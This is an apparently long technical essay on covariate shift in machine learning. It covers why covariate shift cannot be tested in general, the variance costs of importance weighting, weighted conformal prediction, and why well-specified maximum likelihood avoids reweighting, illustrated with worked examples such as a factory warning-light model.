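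Shah and Peters also assume that each example comes from one joint distribution, so the number of deployment examples is random, whereas developers usually have two samples of fixed size. According to *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022), a two-sample problem does not always convert into a test of conditional independence.

The impossibility result still carries over. Suppose there were a valid 5% test for exactly 1,000 training and 738 deployment examples, with 50% power against some concept shift. Someone with a very large pooled sample could run it on the first 1,000 training and first 738 deployment examples, and not reject the null hypothesis if either group were too small. This would be a valid test of conditional independence with almost 50% power, which the theorem rules out. *General Frameworks for Conditional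 Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves a two-sample version directly, building on Shah and Peters's proof.

The theorem still applies if we require the training and deployment inputs to overlap. Assuming a bounded density ratio would exclude cases where the hidden digit reveals whether an example came from training or deployment, since no input could then occur in both. But in factory B the digit reveals y instead. The density ratio there is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for readings with an odd digit and 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57 for the rest, so the overlap is good and the test still fails.

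Factory B is contrived, and He and colleagues doubt that constructions like it explain why tests so often fail in practice. It also matters less to a developer than to a statistician, because a model trained on a realistic amount of data would never learn the rule about the thirtieth digit, so its predictions would be as poor in factory B as in factory A. An alarm in factory B would wrongly indicate that p(y|x) had changed, but the developer would still want it. The theorem rules out a general test of exact covariate shift, but a developer can still test for changes that a realistic model could detect, if she specifies what those changes are.

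### Assumptions that make a test possible

One such assumption is smoothness, which means that similar inputs have similar output distributions. It rules out factory B, where changing the thirtieth digit can raise the probability of a fault from 0 to 1.

Neykov and colleagues calculate how much data a test needs in a smooth problem with one continuous input between 0 and 1, where the two tested variables each have a fixed number of possible values, as a class label and e do. With n examples, the smallest violation a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), and no test can improve on this rate in the worst case. Detecting a violation half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as many examples, whereas halving the margin of error on an error rate takes four times as many.

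Their tests divide the range of inputs into bins and compare examples within each bin. This becomes much harder with more features. With ten bins per feature, ten features produce ten billion bins, nearly all of them empty in any realistic dataset.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, study a version of this method that chooses the bins after looking at the inputs. For covariate shift, it would work as follows:

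1. Group labelled examples with similar inputs, without looking at their outputs or whether they come from training or deployment.
2. Calculate a statistic that measures how much the outputs of training and deployment examples differ within the groups.
3. Shuffle the outputs within each group many times, and recalculate the statistic after each shuffle.
4. Raise an alarm if the original value is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

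If all inputs in a group were identical and covariate shift held, shuffling the outputs would not change their distribution. When the inputs are only similar, the test can reject covariate shift even though it holds. Suppose the probability of a fault equals the sensor reading, and a group contains training machines with readings near 0.2 and deployment machines with readings near 0.4. Their fault rates will be about 20% and 40%, even though p(y|x) has not changed.

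Smaller groups reduce this problem but leave fewer examples to compare in each. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier version of the method divided n examples into a number of groups proportional to n^(2/5), which is on the order of 40 groups for 10,000 examples. They show that groups of two lose at most a constant amount of power when the conditional distributions are smooth. Their limit on false alarms still requires these distributions to be nearly constant within each group.

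A test would also be possible if the developer knew the density ratio exactly. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable when the distribution of one tested variable given the conditioning variable is known. If the two samples are the same size and r is the density ratio at x, an example with input x comes from deployment with probability r/(1 + r). For the warning lights, this probability is 1/3 when the light is on and 3/5 when it is off. The developer could randomly reassign every example to training or deployment with these probabilities, repeat this many times, and check whether the real assignment produces an unusually large difference in outputs.

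Once some labels are available, unlabelled data therefore help to test covariate shift, because they improve the estimate of the density ratio. But the estimate can still be wrong. In factory B, the ratio depends on the thirtieth digit, which any ordinary estimate would miss. An experimenter who sets the sampling probabilities herself does not have to estimate the ratio from data.

*A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) presents a test of the covariate shift assumption, with proven properties under stated conditions. It claims only that methods based on covariate shift "may be plausible" if the test does not reject the assumption. This caution is appropriate because a test with little power will usually fail to reject the assumption even when it is false.

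### Tests that are valid only eventually

One could object that Shah and Peters ask too much of a test by requiring it to control false alarms for all distributions at once. Many standard tests have only a pointwise guarantee. For each distribution that satisfies the hypothesis, the false-alarm rate falls to the chosen level as the sample grows, but the sample size this takes may depend on the distribution. Even the t-test for whether an average is zero has only this kind of guarantee if the distribution can be anything with finite variance, yet it still detects any nonzero average with enough data.

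Sutherland asked whether conditional independence could have a test like this, after earlier papers gave faulty proofs that it could. No such test exists for continuous variables. For any test with a pointwise guarantee at level α, and any ε > 0, there is a violation of conditional independence that the test detects with probability at most α + ε in the limit of unlimited data.

The theorem assumes that all the variables have densities. But the construction in its proof depends only on whether each of the two tested variables is in the upper or lower half of its range, so the argument appears to apply also to a yes-or-no output and the indicator e.

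Pointwise tests are nevertheless more useful than the ones Shah and Peters ruled out. Sutherland measures the strength of a violation by a number Δ between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when conditional independence holds, and constructs a test with a chosen threshold δ. With unlimited data, the probability of an alarm approaches

α + (1 − α) · min(1, Δ/δ)

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the test eventually detects every violation of strength 0.1 or more, and it detects a violation of strength 0.02 with probability 24%. Gradually lowering the threshold as data accumulate would let the test eventually detect every violation, but the false-alarm rate would keep returning to nearly 100% for some distributions that satisfy conditional independence.

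This positive result also applies to binary variables, but it doesn't establish how much data is enough. A developer with 10,000 labels cannot tell from this guarantee alone whether the false-alarm rate has already fallen to 5% or will do so only after a billion labels.

### False alarms from imperfect regressions

Shah and Peters also propose a practical test, the generalised covariance measure. Applied to covariate shift, it uses two regressions on the input, one to predict the output and the other to predict whether an example comes from deployment. The test multiplies the two prediction errors for each example and averages the products. If faults are more common in deployment than the inputs can explain, the average tends to be positive.

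The test works only if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 examples, 1/n is 0.0001. Two regressions that are typically off by 10 percentage points would each have a mean squared error of 0.01, so the product of the errors would also be 0.0001, which is borderline. Choosing a good regression method is more familiar than guessing the whole joint distribution, but it still requires knowledge of the problem. The test can also miss violations that cancel out. If deployment raises the fault rate for half of the inputs and lowers it equally for the other half, the changes may average to zero.

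He and colleagues study a more flexible family of tests, which compare many functions of the variables and can weight regions of the input space differently. They prove that if the developer knew the true regressions, a simple test of this kind would control false alarms at every sample size and detect every violation with enough data. The difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate the regressions, because errors in the estimates look like real dependence and make the tests reject conditional independence too often.

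He et al. find that a test of the covariate shift assumption needs suitable weights over the input space to be sensitive to violations, but that choosing weights for sensitivity also tends to increase false alarms. A developer who uses such a test may therefore reject the assumption when it holds. The test is most useful for finding where in the input space the outputs seem to have changed, so that she can collect more labels there.

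### How often the relationship changes in real data

Researchers have no general figure for how often p(y|x) changes when a model is deployed. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, state that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y|x). This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but their benchmark shows how much accuracy models can lose under shift.

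TableShift contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, education and finance. In each task, the training and deployment cases differ in a known way, such as which school or region they come from. Gardner and colleagues tuned standard tree-based models and compared their accuracy on new cases from the training setting and from the deployment setting. The table shows five of the tasks.

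| What the model predicts | What differs in deployment | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.49 |
| Whether a borrower repays a home-equity credit line | Estimated risk level | −22.58 |
| Whether a low-income person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.46 |
| Whether a diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.94 |
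| Whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.25 |

The median loss over all 15 tasks was about 5 points. This overstates the usual loss because the researchers deliberately chose tasks with a significant difference in accuracy.

The losses also don't show that p(y|x) changed, since accuracy can fall under covariate shift alone, as it does with the warning lights. Across the benchmark's tasks and models, accuracy on the training side and the change in p(y) together accounted for 99% of the variation in deployment accuracy. But p(y) can change under covariate shift, label shift or concept shift, so this pattern does not identify the cause.

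Replication projects provide more direct evidence because they repeat the same study with different groups of people. If the groups differed only in measured characteristics such as age and education, adjusting for those characteristics should explain the differences in results. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) tests this in two replication projects by predicting the result in one setting from data in another and counting how often the prediction interval contains the actual result. Intervals that adjust for the observed covariate shift contain the actual result less often than they should, so sampling error and the measured characteristics are not enough to explain how the results vary.

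The same study also finds that the size of the observed covariate shift helps predict a limit on the unknown change in the conditional distribution. Prediction intervals based on this relationship contained the results as often as intended and were considerably shorter than the alternatives. They also assume that the relationship will hold in new settings, but past replications can support that assumption.

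Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual definition of concept shift cannot be applied when some deployment inputs are outside the training support, because there is no training relationship to compare there. They instead match training inputs with nearby deployment inputs, choosing the pairs that minimize the total distance, and average the difference between the output distributions in each pair. This average can be estimated from labelled samples, and they use it to bound the model's deployment error.

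However, measured concept shift can be positive even when covariate shift holds. If the probability of a fault equals the sensor reading, and every reading is 0.2 in training and 0.4 in deployment, the measured concept shift is 0.2 even though the same rule applies in both. The measure is useful for bounding error, but a positive value isn't evidence that the relationship between inputs and outputs has changed.

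### Variables missing from the input

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes changes in p(y|x) as prevalent in tabular data and attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders. A confounder is a variable that influences both the inputs and the output. The study tests its methods on 7,650 pairs of places, each with one place for training and one for deployment. The data cover income, mobility and public health insurance.

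A missing variable can break covariate shift even if the underlying process is the same everywhere. Let u be a variable that affects the output but is not part of the input. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x, u) · p(u|x), summing over the values of u

If p(u|x) changes, p(y|x) will usually change too, even when p(y|x, u) stays fixed. Suppose that, among machines with unlit warning lights, 10% of new machines and 50% of old ones have a fault, and that 90% of machines with lit lights have a fault, whatever their age. If half of the unlit machines in training are old, their fault rate is 30%. If all of the unlit machines in deployment are old, their fault rate is 50%. The model's error rate in deployment is then 40%, as it was with the wiring fault, instead of the 25% expected under covariate shift.

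In this example, the covariate shift assumption fails when the input is the light alone but holds when the input includes the machine's age, even though nothing about how machines break has changed. Whether the assumption is true depends partly on which variables the developer chose to record. The same applies to a model that predicts income from education and occupation but has no information about local wages, because people with the same education and occupation can earn different incomes in different places.

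Recording more variables is the obvious response, but it requires training data with broader coverage. In the factory, the training data must now include old machines as well as new ones, and each additional variable makes it more likely that some combination of values in deployment was rare or absent in training.

Adding a variable can make the covariate shift assumption false even if it held without that variable. Suppose the developer adds whether a machine has a repair ticket, and technicians write tickets for most faults in one factory but only for serious ones in another. In the second factory, a machine without a ticket is then more likely to have a fault, even if the warning light has the same relationship to faults in both.

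One way to choose variables is to look for a set that makes the relationship stable. Shah and Peters describe invariant prediction, which uses data from several environments to test, for each subset of the inputs, whether the output is independent of the environment given that subset. The method is meant to identify the variables that cause the output. With 20 inputs there are more than a million subsets, and each test faces the difficulties described above.

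In other tasks, the input alone determines the correct answer. For example, the source of a question does not affect whether a number is prime or whether a chess move is legal in a fully specified position. In these cases p(y|x) cannot change, because it is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. A model may still fail on unfamiliar inputs, but not because of concept shift.

Image recognition is often close to this ideal. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* says that shifts in p(x) are prevalent in computer vision because high-quality human labels are consistent across different images. But this consistency depends on labellers following the same rules. If one team labels stools as chairs and another does not, the correct label for the same picture depends on the team. A blurred medical scan, unlike a clear picture of a chair, also may not contain enough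 information to settle the diagnosis.

### Labels describe past deployment

Even a perfect sample of labelled deployment cases describes only the period it came from. Predicting next month's error rate from it requires assuming that p(x) and p(y|x) will stay roughly the same, and we cannot check this until we have data from next month.

Developers can shorten the gap by collecting labels continuously. Suppose a model's error rate jumps from 25% to 40%, and the developer raises an alarm if a sample's error rate exceeds 32.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, labels for 267 randomly chosen inputs are enough to keep the chances of a false alarm and of a missed jump each below 5%. At 50 labels a day, collecting them takes six days.

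The delay in getting labels is much longer when the correct output takes time to appear. If a lender must wait three years to learn whether a borrower repaid, the labels it gets today are for loans it made three years ago. The lender also gets no repayment data for the applicants it rejected, so its labels are not a random sample of the applicants the model scored.

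## What reweighting and a correct model each guarantee

A developer who accepts the covariate shift assumption, perhaps because she knows how the training cases were selected, can use either of the two approaches that Amodei and colleagues reviewed. She can reweight her training examples, or she can fit a model family that she believes is well specified.

### Why weighted training data imitate deployment

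Write w(x) for the density ratio p*(x)/p0(x), and ℓ(x, y) for a model's loss on an example. The expected weighted loss on the training distribution, summed over all x and y, is

Σ p0(x) · p0(y|x) · [p*(x)/p0(x)] · ℓ(x, y) = Σ p*(x) · p0(y|x) · ℓ(x, y)

because p0(x) cancels. Under covariate shift p0(y|x) equals p*(y|x), so the right-hand side is the deployment risk. In the warning-light example, the model's mistakes make up 5% of training cases with the light on, which have weight 0.5, and 15% with the light off, which have weight 1.5. The weighted error rate is 0.5 · 0.05 + 1.5 · 0.15 = 25%, as before.

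The weighted average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023, *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*). This holds for any fixed model, however bad. Apart from covariate shift, the derivation requires only that every deployment input can also occur in training, since otherwise w(x) has no finite value.

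In practice the method, usually called importance weighting, has three steps:

1. Estimate the density ratio from the training and deployment inputs.
2. Give each labelled training example its estimated ratio as a weight.
3. Average the weighted losses to evaluate an existing model, or choose new parameters that minimise this average.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, describe a simple way to do the first step. They pool the training and deployment inputs, label each one by its source, and fit a classifier that outputs the probability p̂(x) that an input came from deployment. The odds p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) are proportional to the density ratio. If the two samples are the same size, an input with p̂(x) = 0.75 has a weight of 3. With random forests, p̂(x) was sometimes exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so they limited it to between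 0.01 and 0.99.

Reweighting therefore also needs a good model, but of the inputs. The developer has plenty of inputs from both distributions, so she can check, for example, whether the weighted training patients have the same average age as the deployment patients. She has no such check on p(y|x) in deployment.

### The price of large weights

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any particular sample. Suppose there is one input, whose distribution is N(0, 1) in training (normal with mean 0 and variance 1) and N(m, 1) in deployment. The density ratio is

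w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

For a training input x, the expected value of exp(tx) is exp(t²/2). Setting t = 2m gives the mean squared weight:

E[w(x)²] = exp(−m²) · exp(2m²) = exp(m²)

The mean weight is always 1, so a large mean square implies that a few examples carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative. Tibshirani and colleagues give a common rule of thumb for it:

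(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

In a large enough sample, the effective sample size is close to n/E[w²]. A shift of m = 2 reduces it about 55-fold, so 10,000 training examples are equivalent to about 183. A shift of m = 3 reduces it about 8,100-fold, so the same 10,000 are equivalent to about one.

The loss is so severe because half of the deployment inputs are above 3 when m = 3, while only 13 or 14 of the 10,000 training inputs are. If a model has a 25% chance of being wrong at every input, the weighted estimate of its error rate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points at m = 2 and 45 points at m = 3. An estimate from 10,000 labeled deployment cases would have a standard error of 0.4 points.

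The rule of thumb can also overstate the effective sample size. At m = 3, most of the mean squared weight comes from inputs near 6, which a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not contain, so a developer who applies the formula to her own sample will usually get an effective size in the tens.

Small shifts in many independent inputs accumulate because the exponents add. If 100 such inputs each move by 0.2 standard deviations, the effective sample size shrinks 55-fold, as it would if one input moved by 2 standard deviations.

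A change in spread can be worse still. If the deployment distribution is N(0, s²), the mean squared weight is

1/(s · √(2 − s²)) for s² < 2

This is only 1.15 at s² = 1.5 and 2.3 at s² = 1.9, but becomes infinite once s² reaches 2, because the squared weights grow with distance from zero at least as fast as the training density falls. The weighted average still converges to the deployment risk, but its variance is infinite, so a standard error calculated from the sample is meaningless.

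Reweighting works better when the inputs are less spread out in deployment than in training. If they are distributed as N(0, 1) in training and N(0, 0.25) in deployment, reweighting reduces the effective sample size by about a third. If the two distributions are swapped, the weights have infinite variance. A developer who can choose her training inputs should therefore make them more spread out than she expects the deployment inputs to be.

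### Reducing the variance

A common remedy is to truncate the weights, replacing any weight above a cap with the cap. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) uses the cap √(nV²), where V² is an upper bound on the mean squared weight. On average, at most one of the n training examples has a weight above this cap, so truncation limits rare, very large weights and changes little else.

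A lower cap reduces the variance further but introduces bias. At m = 2, a cap of 10 would underweight inputs above 2.15, which make up 44% of deployment and are the cases the developer most needs to know about.

*Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* compares weighted fits with and without truncation in a simulation where training inputs cluster around −1 and deployment inputs around 1. Truncation made the deployment error more stable across 200 repetitions. The paper builds on this to construct confidence sets for the whole regression function (the average output at each input), measuring distance on the deployment distribution. Its main theorems treat the density ratio as known.

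Another remedy is to predict the loss. Let g(x) be any fixed guess at the model's loss on input x. The developer averages g over the unlabelled deployment inputs, then adds the weighted average of ℓ(x, y) − g(x) over the training examples. The sum's expected value is still the deployment risk for any g, because the second average corrects the errors in the first. Large weights now multiply only the errors in g, so a good guess removes much of the variance.

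Statisticians developed estimators of this kind for missing data. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, connect them to prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of true labels with a model's predictions for many unlabelled cases. They extend this method to covariate shift and to measures such as a classifier's true and false positive rates. They prove that, without a shift, using the predictions never increases the estimate's variance in large samples if the developer chooses well how much the predictions influence it. They also note that reaching the lowest possible variance requires a model that captures the average output at every input, which almost never happens in practice.

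### Prediction intervals with a coverage guarantee

Reweighting can also correct statements about individual predictions. Conformal prediction produces an interval that contains the correct output with a chosen probability, such as 90%, without assuming that the model is accurate. In the simplest version, the developer holds out some labelled examples from fitting and records the size of the model's error on each. Each new interval extends on both sides of the prediction by about the 90th percentile of those errors.

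This guarantee requires the new example to come from the same distribution as the ones set aside. Tibshirani and colleagues restore it under covariate shift by weighting the recorded errors. An error at training input xᵢ receives the share

w(xᵢ) / (Σ w(xⱼ) + w(x))

where x is the new input. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinitely large error. For 90% coverage, the interval is therefore infinitely long whenever the new input has more than 10% of the total weight. This is inconvenient, but it tells the user that the training data contain too little evidence about that input.

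They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage. To create a covariate shift, they resampled the test cases with known weights. The table shows average coverage over 5,000 random splits of the data.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | None | 90.2% |
| Covariate shift | None | 82.2% |
| Covariate shift | True density ratio | 90.8% |
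| Covariate shift | Estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Covariate shift | Estimated by random forest | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without. Unweighted data with the same effective sample size gave almost exactly the same variation, so the smaller effective sample explains the increase. The experiment was favourable to the method, since covariate shift held by construction, there were only five inputs, and logistic regression had the right form for the ratio. The formal guarantee also assumes the ratio is known, and the result for estimated ratios is empirical.

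The coverage guarantee is an average over deployment inputs, so intervals may cover the true value too often for easy cases and too rarely for hard ones. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that if a method guarantees 90% coverage at every value of a continuous input, for all distributions, its intervals must have infinite expected length.

The deployment distribution must also be fixed in advance. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard method does not allow the deployment inputs to depend on the training data. The inputs depend on the training data when, for example, a laboratory uses its trained model to choose which molecules to test next.

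*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same approach for label shift, with weights that depend on the output instead of the input. In the warning-light example, faulty machines get weight 1/3 and sound ones get weight 2, which gives the label-shift error rate of 0.15/3 + 0.05 · 2 = 15%. The developer must therefore know which kind of shift occurred to choose the weights.

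### One best parameter for every input distribution

A well-specified model does not need weights. Let f(y|x; β) be the probability that a model with parameters β gives to output y for input x, and suppose that some β* makes it equal to the true p(y|x). The usual loss is −log f(y|x; β), and maximum likelihood estimation chooses the β with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

At any input, the expected loss is lowest when f(y|x; β) equals the true p(y|x). The parameter β* achieves this at every input. Changing how often each input occurs therefore cannot make another parameter better than β*, so β* is the best parameter for both the training and deployment distributions.

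In the warning-light example, suppose the model family has one fault rate for machines whose light is on and another for those whose light is off. The best values are 90% and 30%, however many lights are on. With a misspecified family that has a single fault rate for all machines, the best value would change from 60% in training to 45% in deployment.

When the model family is well specified, the only remaining problem is that a finite sample gives an estimate β̂ instead of β* itself. Shimodaira's result favours unweighted fitting in large samples, but it left open whether unweighted fitting works well with limited data and whether an algorithm that isn't a weighted likelihood method could do better.

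Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer both questions using Fisher information. This is the expected second derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters, evaluated at their true values β*. It measures how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from β*, and it is a matrix when there are several parameters. I_S is its value on the training (source) inputs, and I_T is its value on the deployment (target) inputs.

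The two matrices have different roles. In large samples, the variance of β̂ is about I_S⁻¹/n, so informative training inputs make the estimate more precise. I_T determines how much an error in β̂ matters in deployment. Together they give the approximate expected excess risk, which is the amount by which the deployment risk of β̂ exceeds that of β*:

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / (2n)

Ge and colleagues prove that, for large enough n, the excess risk is at most a constant times Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Here d is the number of parameters, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The theorem requires a smooth loss with a single minimum, among other conditions, but not a bounded density ratio.

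They also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm and any sufficiently large n, there are parameters near a given starting point for which the expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/(50n). Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to constants and a logarithmic factor, meaning that no method has a better worst case beyond those factors. The lower bound holds even for algorithms that know p0(x) and p*(x) exactly, so unlabelled deployment inputs can improve the worst case by at most the same factors.

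### A regression with one input

Suppose y = βx + noise, and the noise is N(0, 1) at every input. Apart from a constant, the loss is ½(y − βx)², and its second derivative with respect to β is x². The Fisher information is therefore the average of x², which is 1 for training inputs from N(0, 1) and 1 + m² for deployment inputs from N(m, 1). The trace is

I_T/I_S = 1 + m²

At m = 3 it is 10. With 10,000 training examples, the expected excess risk is about 10/20,000 = 0.0005, or a thousandth of the unavoidable expected loss of 0.5 from the noise.

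Weighted maximum likelihood also finds the right β, but much less efficiently. The standard large-sample variance formula, which Ge and colleagues attribute to Shimodaira, replaces the trace with exp(m²) · (1 + 4m²)/(1 + m²). The table compares the two methods, and dividing an entry in either of its last two columns by 2n gives the approximate excess risk.

| Deployment inputs | Mean squared weight | Unweighted regression | Weighted regression |
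|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N(1, 1) | 2.7 | 2 | 6.8 |
| N(2, 1) | 55 | 5 | 186 |
| N(3, 1) | 8,100 | 10 | 30,000 |
| N(0, 1.5) | 1.15 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| N(0, 2) | infinite | 2 | infinite |

At m = 3, the weighted regression needs about 3,000 times as many examples as the unweighted one to achieve the same excess risk. Weighting makes the fit depend mainly on a few points on the far right, even though every training example could help estimate the slope.

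The contrast grows with the number of inputs. For d independent inputs whose means move by a vector α and whose variance in deployment is σ², Ge and colleagues obtain a trace of ‖α‖² + σ²d. If 100 inputs each move by 0.2 standard deviations and the variance stays at 1, the trace rises only from 100 to 104. The same shift makes the effective sample for importance weighting 55 times smaller.

However, the trace equals the number of parameters d when there is no shift, so the bound is useful only if there are many more examples than parameters. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, but adding parameters to make a model family more expressive also weakens the bound. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a neural network with more parameters than training examples.

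### Predicting beyond the training support

A well-specified model can predict accurately at inputs that the training distribution never produces. Suppose the training inputs in the regression are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the only deployment input is x = 10. The density ratio does not exist, so reweighting is impossible. But the trace is still finite, since I_S is 1/3 and I_T is 100, and it equals 300. With 10,000 training examples, the standard error of the predicted average output at x = 10 is only 0.17.

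One example in Ge and colleagues' paper has the same property. The training inputs for a logistic regression lie on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the deployment inputs lie on the same surface shifted by a distance r. The two surfaces meet only in a set with probability zero under both distributions, yet the trace is only of order d + r². Ge and colleagues' proof needs a sample size that grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶), though they say this may be more than necessary.

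This ability to extrapolate comes from the assumed form of the model. Suppose the average output in a second world equals x up to x = 1 and then stays at 1. The training data have the same distribution as in a world where the line continues with slope 1, and covariate shift holds in both. The fitted model predicts about 10 at x = 10, but the true average in the second world is 1. The calculated standard error is still 0.17, so the error of 9 is more than 50 times the standard error.

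More training data of the same kind would shrink the standard error without bringing the prediction closer to 1. A developer needs some other reason to believe the relationship is a straight line, such as a law of physics or experiments at larger values of x.

### When the form of the relationship is unknown

Nonparametric methods assume something weaker than a formula with a fixed number of parameters, usually that the relationship is smooth. Kernel ridge regression, for example, chooses the function that minimises squared error on the training data plus a penalty for roughness.

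Ma and colleagues study this method when the true regression function is in the family of functions the method can fit and the density ratio is at most B everywhere. They prove that the unweighted version is minimax optimal, up to logarithmic factors, if the developer chooses the right penalty, which requires knowing B but not the ratio at each input. In one standard case, the error bound is proportional to (B/n)^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, so it is four times as large when B is 8 as when there is no shift and B is 1.

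The best penalty becomes smaller as B grows, because a penalty suited to the training distribution may smooth away details in regions that are rare in training and common in deployment. For the same reason, a method that is optimal without a shift can fail under one. This method chooses the function with the lowest training error among those no rougher than a fixed limit that the true function also meets. Ma and colleagues construct problems in which B grows as n^(2/3) and this method's error never falls towards zero, while kernel ridge regression's error falls roughly as n^(−2/9).

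This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Ge and colleagues, even though the failing method is a form of maximum likelihood when the noise is normal. Their theorem assumes a family with a fixed number of parameters and a sample large enough for that family, whereas Ma and colleagues allow infinitely many parameters and consider the worst pair of input distributions at each sample size.

If the density ratio is unbounded but its mean square is finite, Ma and colleagues use kernel ridge regression with truncated weights, which is again minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. Weighting can therefore help even when fitting a well-specified nonparametric model.

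Gogolashvili and colleagues bound the error of weighting without truncation. For a finite-dimensional family, their bound shrinks as n^(−1/2) when the ratio is bounded, but it may shrink only as n^(−1/4) when the ratio is unbounded. At the slower rate, halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times as many. Even the slower rate requires limits on all the moments of the ratio, and two normal distributions with equal variances and different means violate those limits, however close the means are.

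Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure the difficulty of a shift without using the density ratio. They compare the probability that the training and deployment distributions give to a small region around each deployment input. As the region's radius r shrinks, the ratio of training to deployment probability can fall as fast as r^γ, where γ is the transfer exponent. A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0, the easiest case. If some deployment inputs are outside the training support, γ is infinite and training labels bring little benefit.

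This measure allows for some shifts that reweighting cannot handle. If training inputs fill a cube and deployment inputs lie on a flat surface inside it, the density ratio does not exist, but γ is only 1. A method that predicts from nearby examples can still work because every deployment input has training inputs around it.

For normal distributions that are far enough apart, γ is infinite, and Kpotufe and Martinet suggest that such cases may be hard for any method. Their lower bounds apply even to a learner that knows both input distributions exactly. But in the straight-line regression, moving a normal distribution by m made the problem harder by a factor of only 1 + m², because that analysis assumes the relationship is a line.

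### Choosing between the two methods

| | Reweighting | Well-specified parametric model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption besides covariate shift | Training inputs cover deployment inputs, and the density ratio is known or well estimated | The family contains the true p(y\|x), and the training data determine its parameters |
| Deployment inputs needed | Many, unless the ratio is known | None for fitting |
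| Cost of moving N(0, 1) to N(m, 1) | Effective sample shrinks by exp(m²) | Excess risk grows by 1 + m² in the one-input regression |
| Inputs outside the training support | No estimate | Extrapolation from the assumed form |
| Typical sign of trouble | Very large weights | Often none in the regions where training data are scarce |

The choice also depends on whether the developer wants to fit a model or evaluate one. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* observes that weighting is generally necessary for an unbiased estimate of deployment risk, but may be unnecessary for finding the best predictor if the model is correctly specified. A developer could therefore fit a model without weights, then use weights to evaluate it on held-out labelled examples.

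She could also estimate the model's expected loss without weights, using its own probabilities at the deployment inputs. For the warning lights, fitted fault rates of 90% and 30% give the correct error rate of 25%. When the shift is large, this estimate has much less variance than the weighted one, but it relies on the fitted probabilities it is meant to check, so if they are wrong, it will usually be wrong too.

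Weighting may have little effect on how large neural networks fit the data. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Byrd and Lipton in which weights influenced a network early in training, but the effect faded once the network separated the training classes. When the loss on every training example is close to zero, multiplying it by a weight changes little.

With smaller models, the developer can fit with and without weights and compare the results. If the family is well specified, the two fits converge to the same function, so a difference too large to be sampling error is evidence that the family is wrong or the regularisation too strong. The comparison uses only training labels, so it can't test whether covariate shift holds. It is also least sensitive when the shift is large, because the weighted fit then has such a small effective sample that only a very large difference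 is detectable.

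## What happens when the model is slightly wrong

A well-specified model family has one set of parameters that is best for every input distribution. In a misspecified family, the best parameters usually change with the input distribution, so even unlimited training data lead to a model that is best only for the training distribution.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the correct output is always y = x², and a developer fits a straight line by least squares. If her training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1], the best line is y = x − 1/6. It is too low by 1/6 at both ends and too high by 1/12 in the middle, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.006.

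In deployment, the inputs are spread evenly over [1, 2]. If we write x as 1 + u, the gap between the curve and the line is u² + u + 1/6. The average of its square over u from 0 to 1 is 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times the training error. At x = 2, the line predicts about 1.83, but the correct output is 4. Covariate shift holds throughout, because y = x² at every input.

The family of straight lines does contain a good model for deployment, but it is a bad model for the training inputs:

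| Line | Best for inputs spread over | Mean squared error on [0, 1] | Mean squared error on [1, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | [0, 1] | 1/180 | 241/180 |
| 3x − 13/6 | [1, 2] | 241/180 | 1/180 |
| 2x − 2/3 | [0, 2] | 16/180 | 16/180 |

A few training inputs from [1, 2] help only a little. If 2% of the training inputs come from [1, 2] and the rest from [0, 1], the best line is about 1.22x − 0.26, and its error on [1, 2] is still 0.85.

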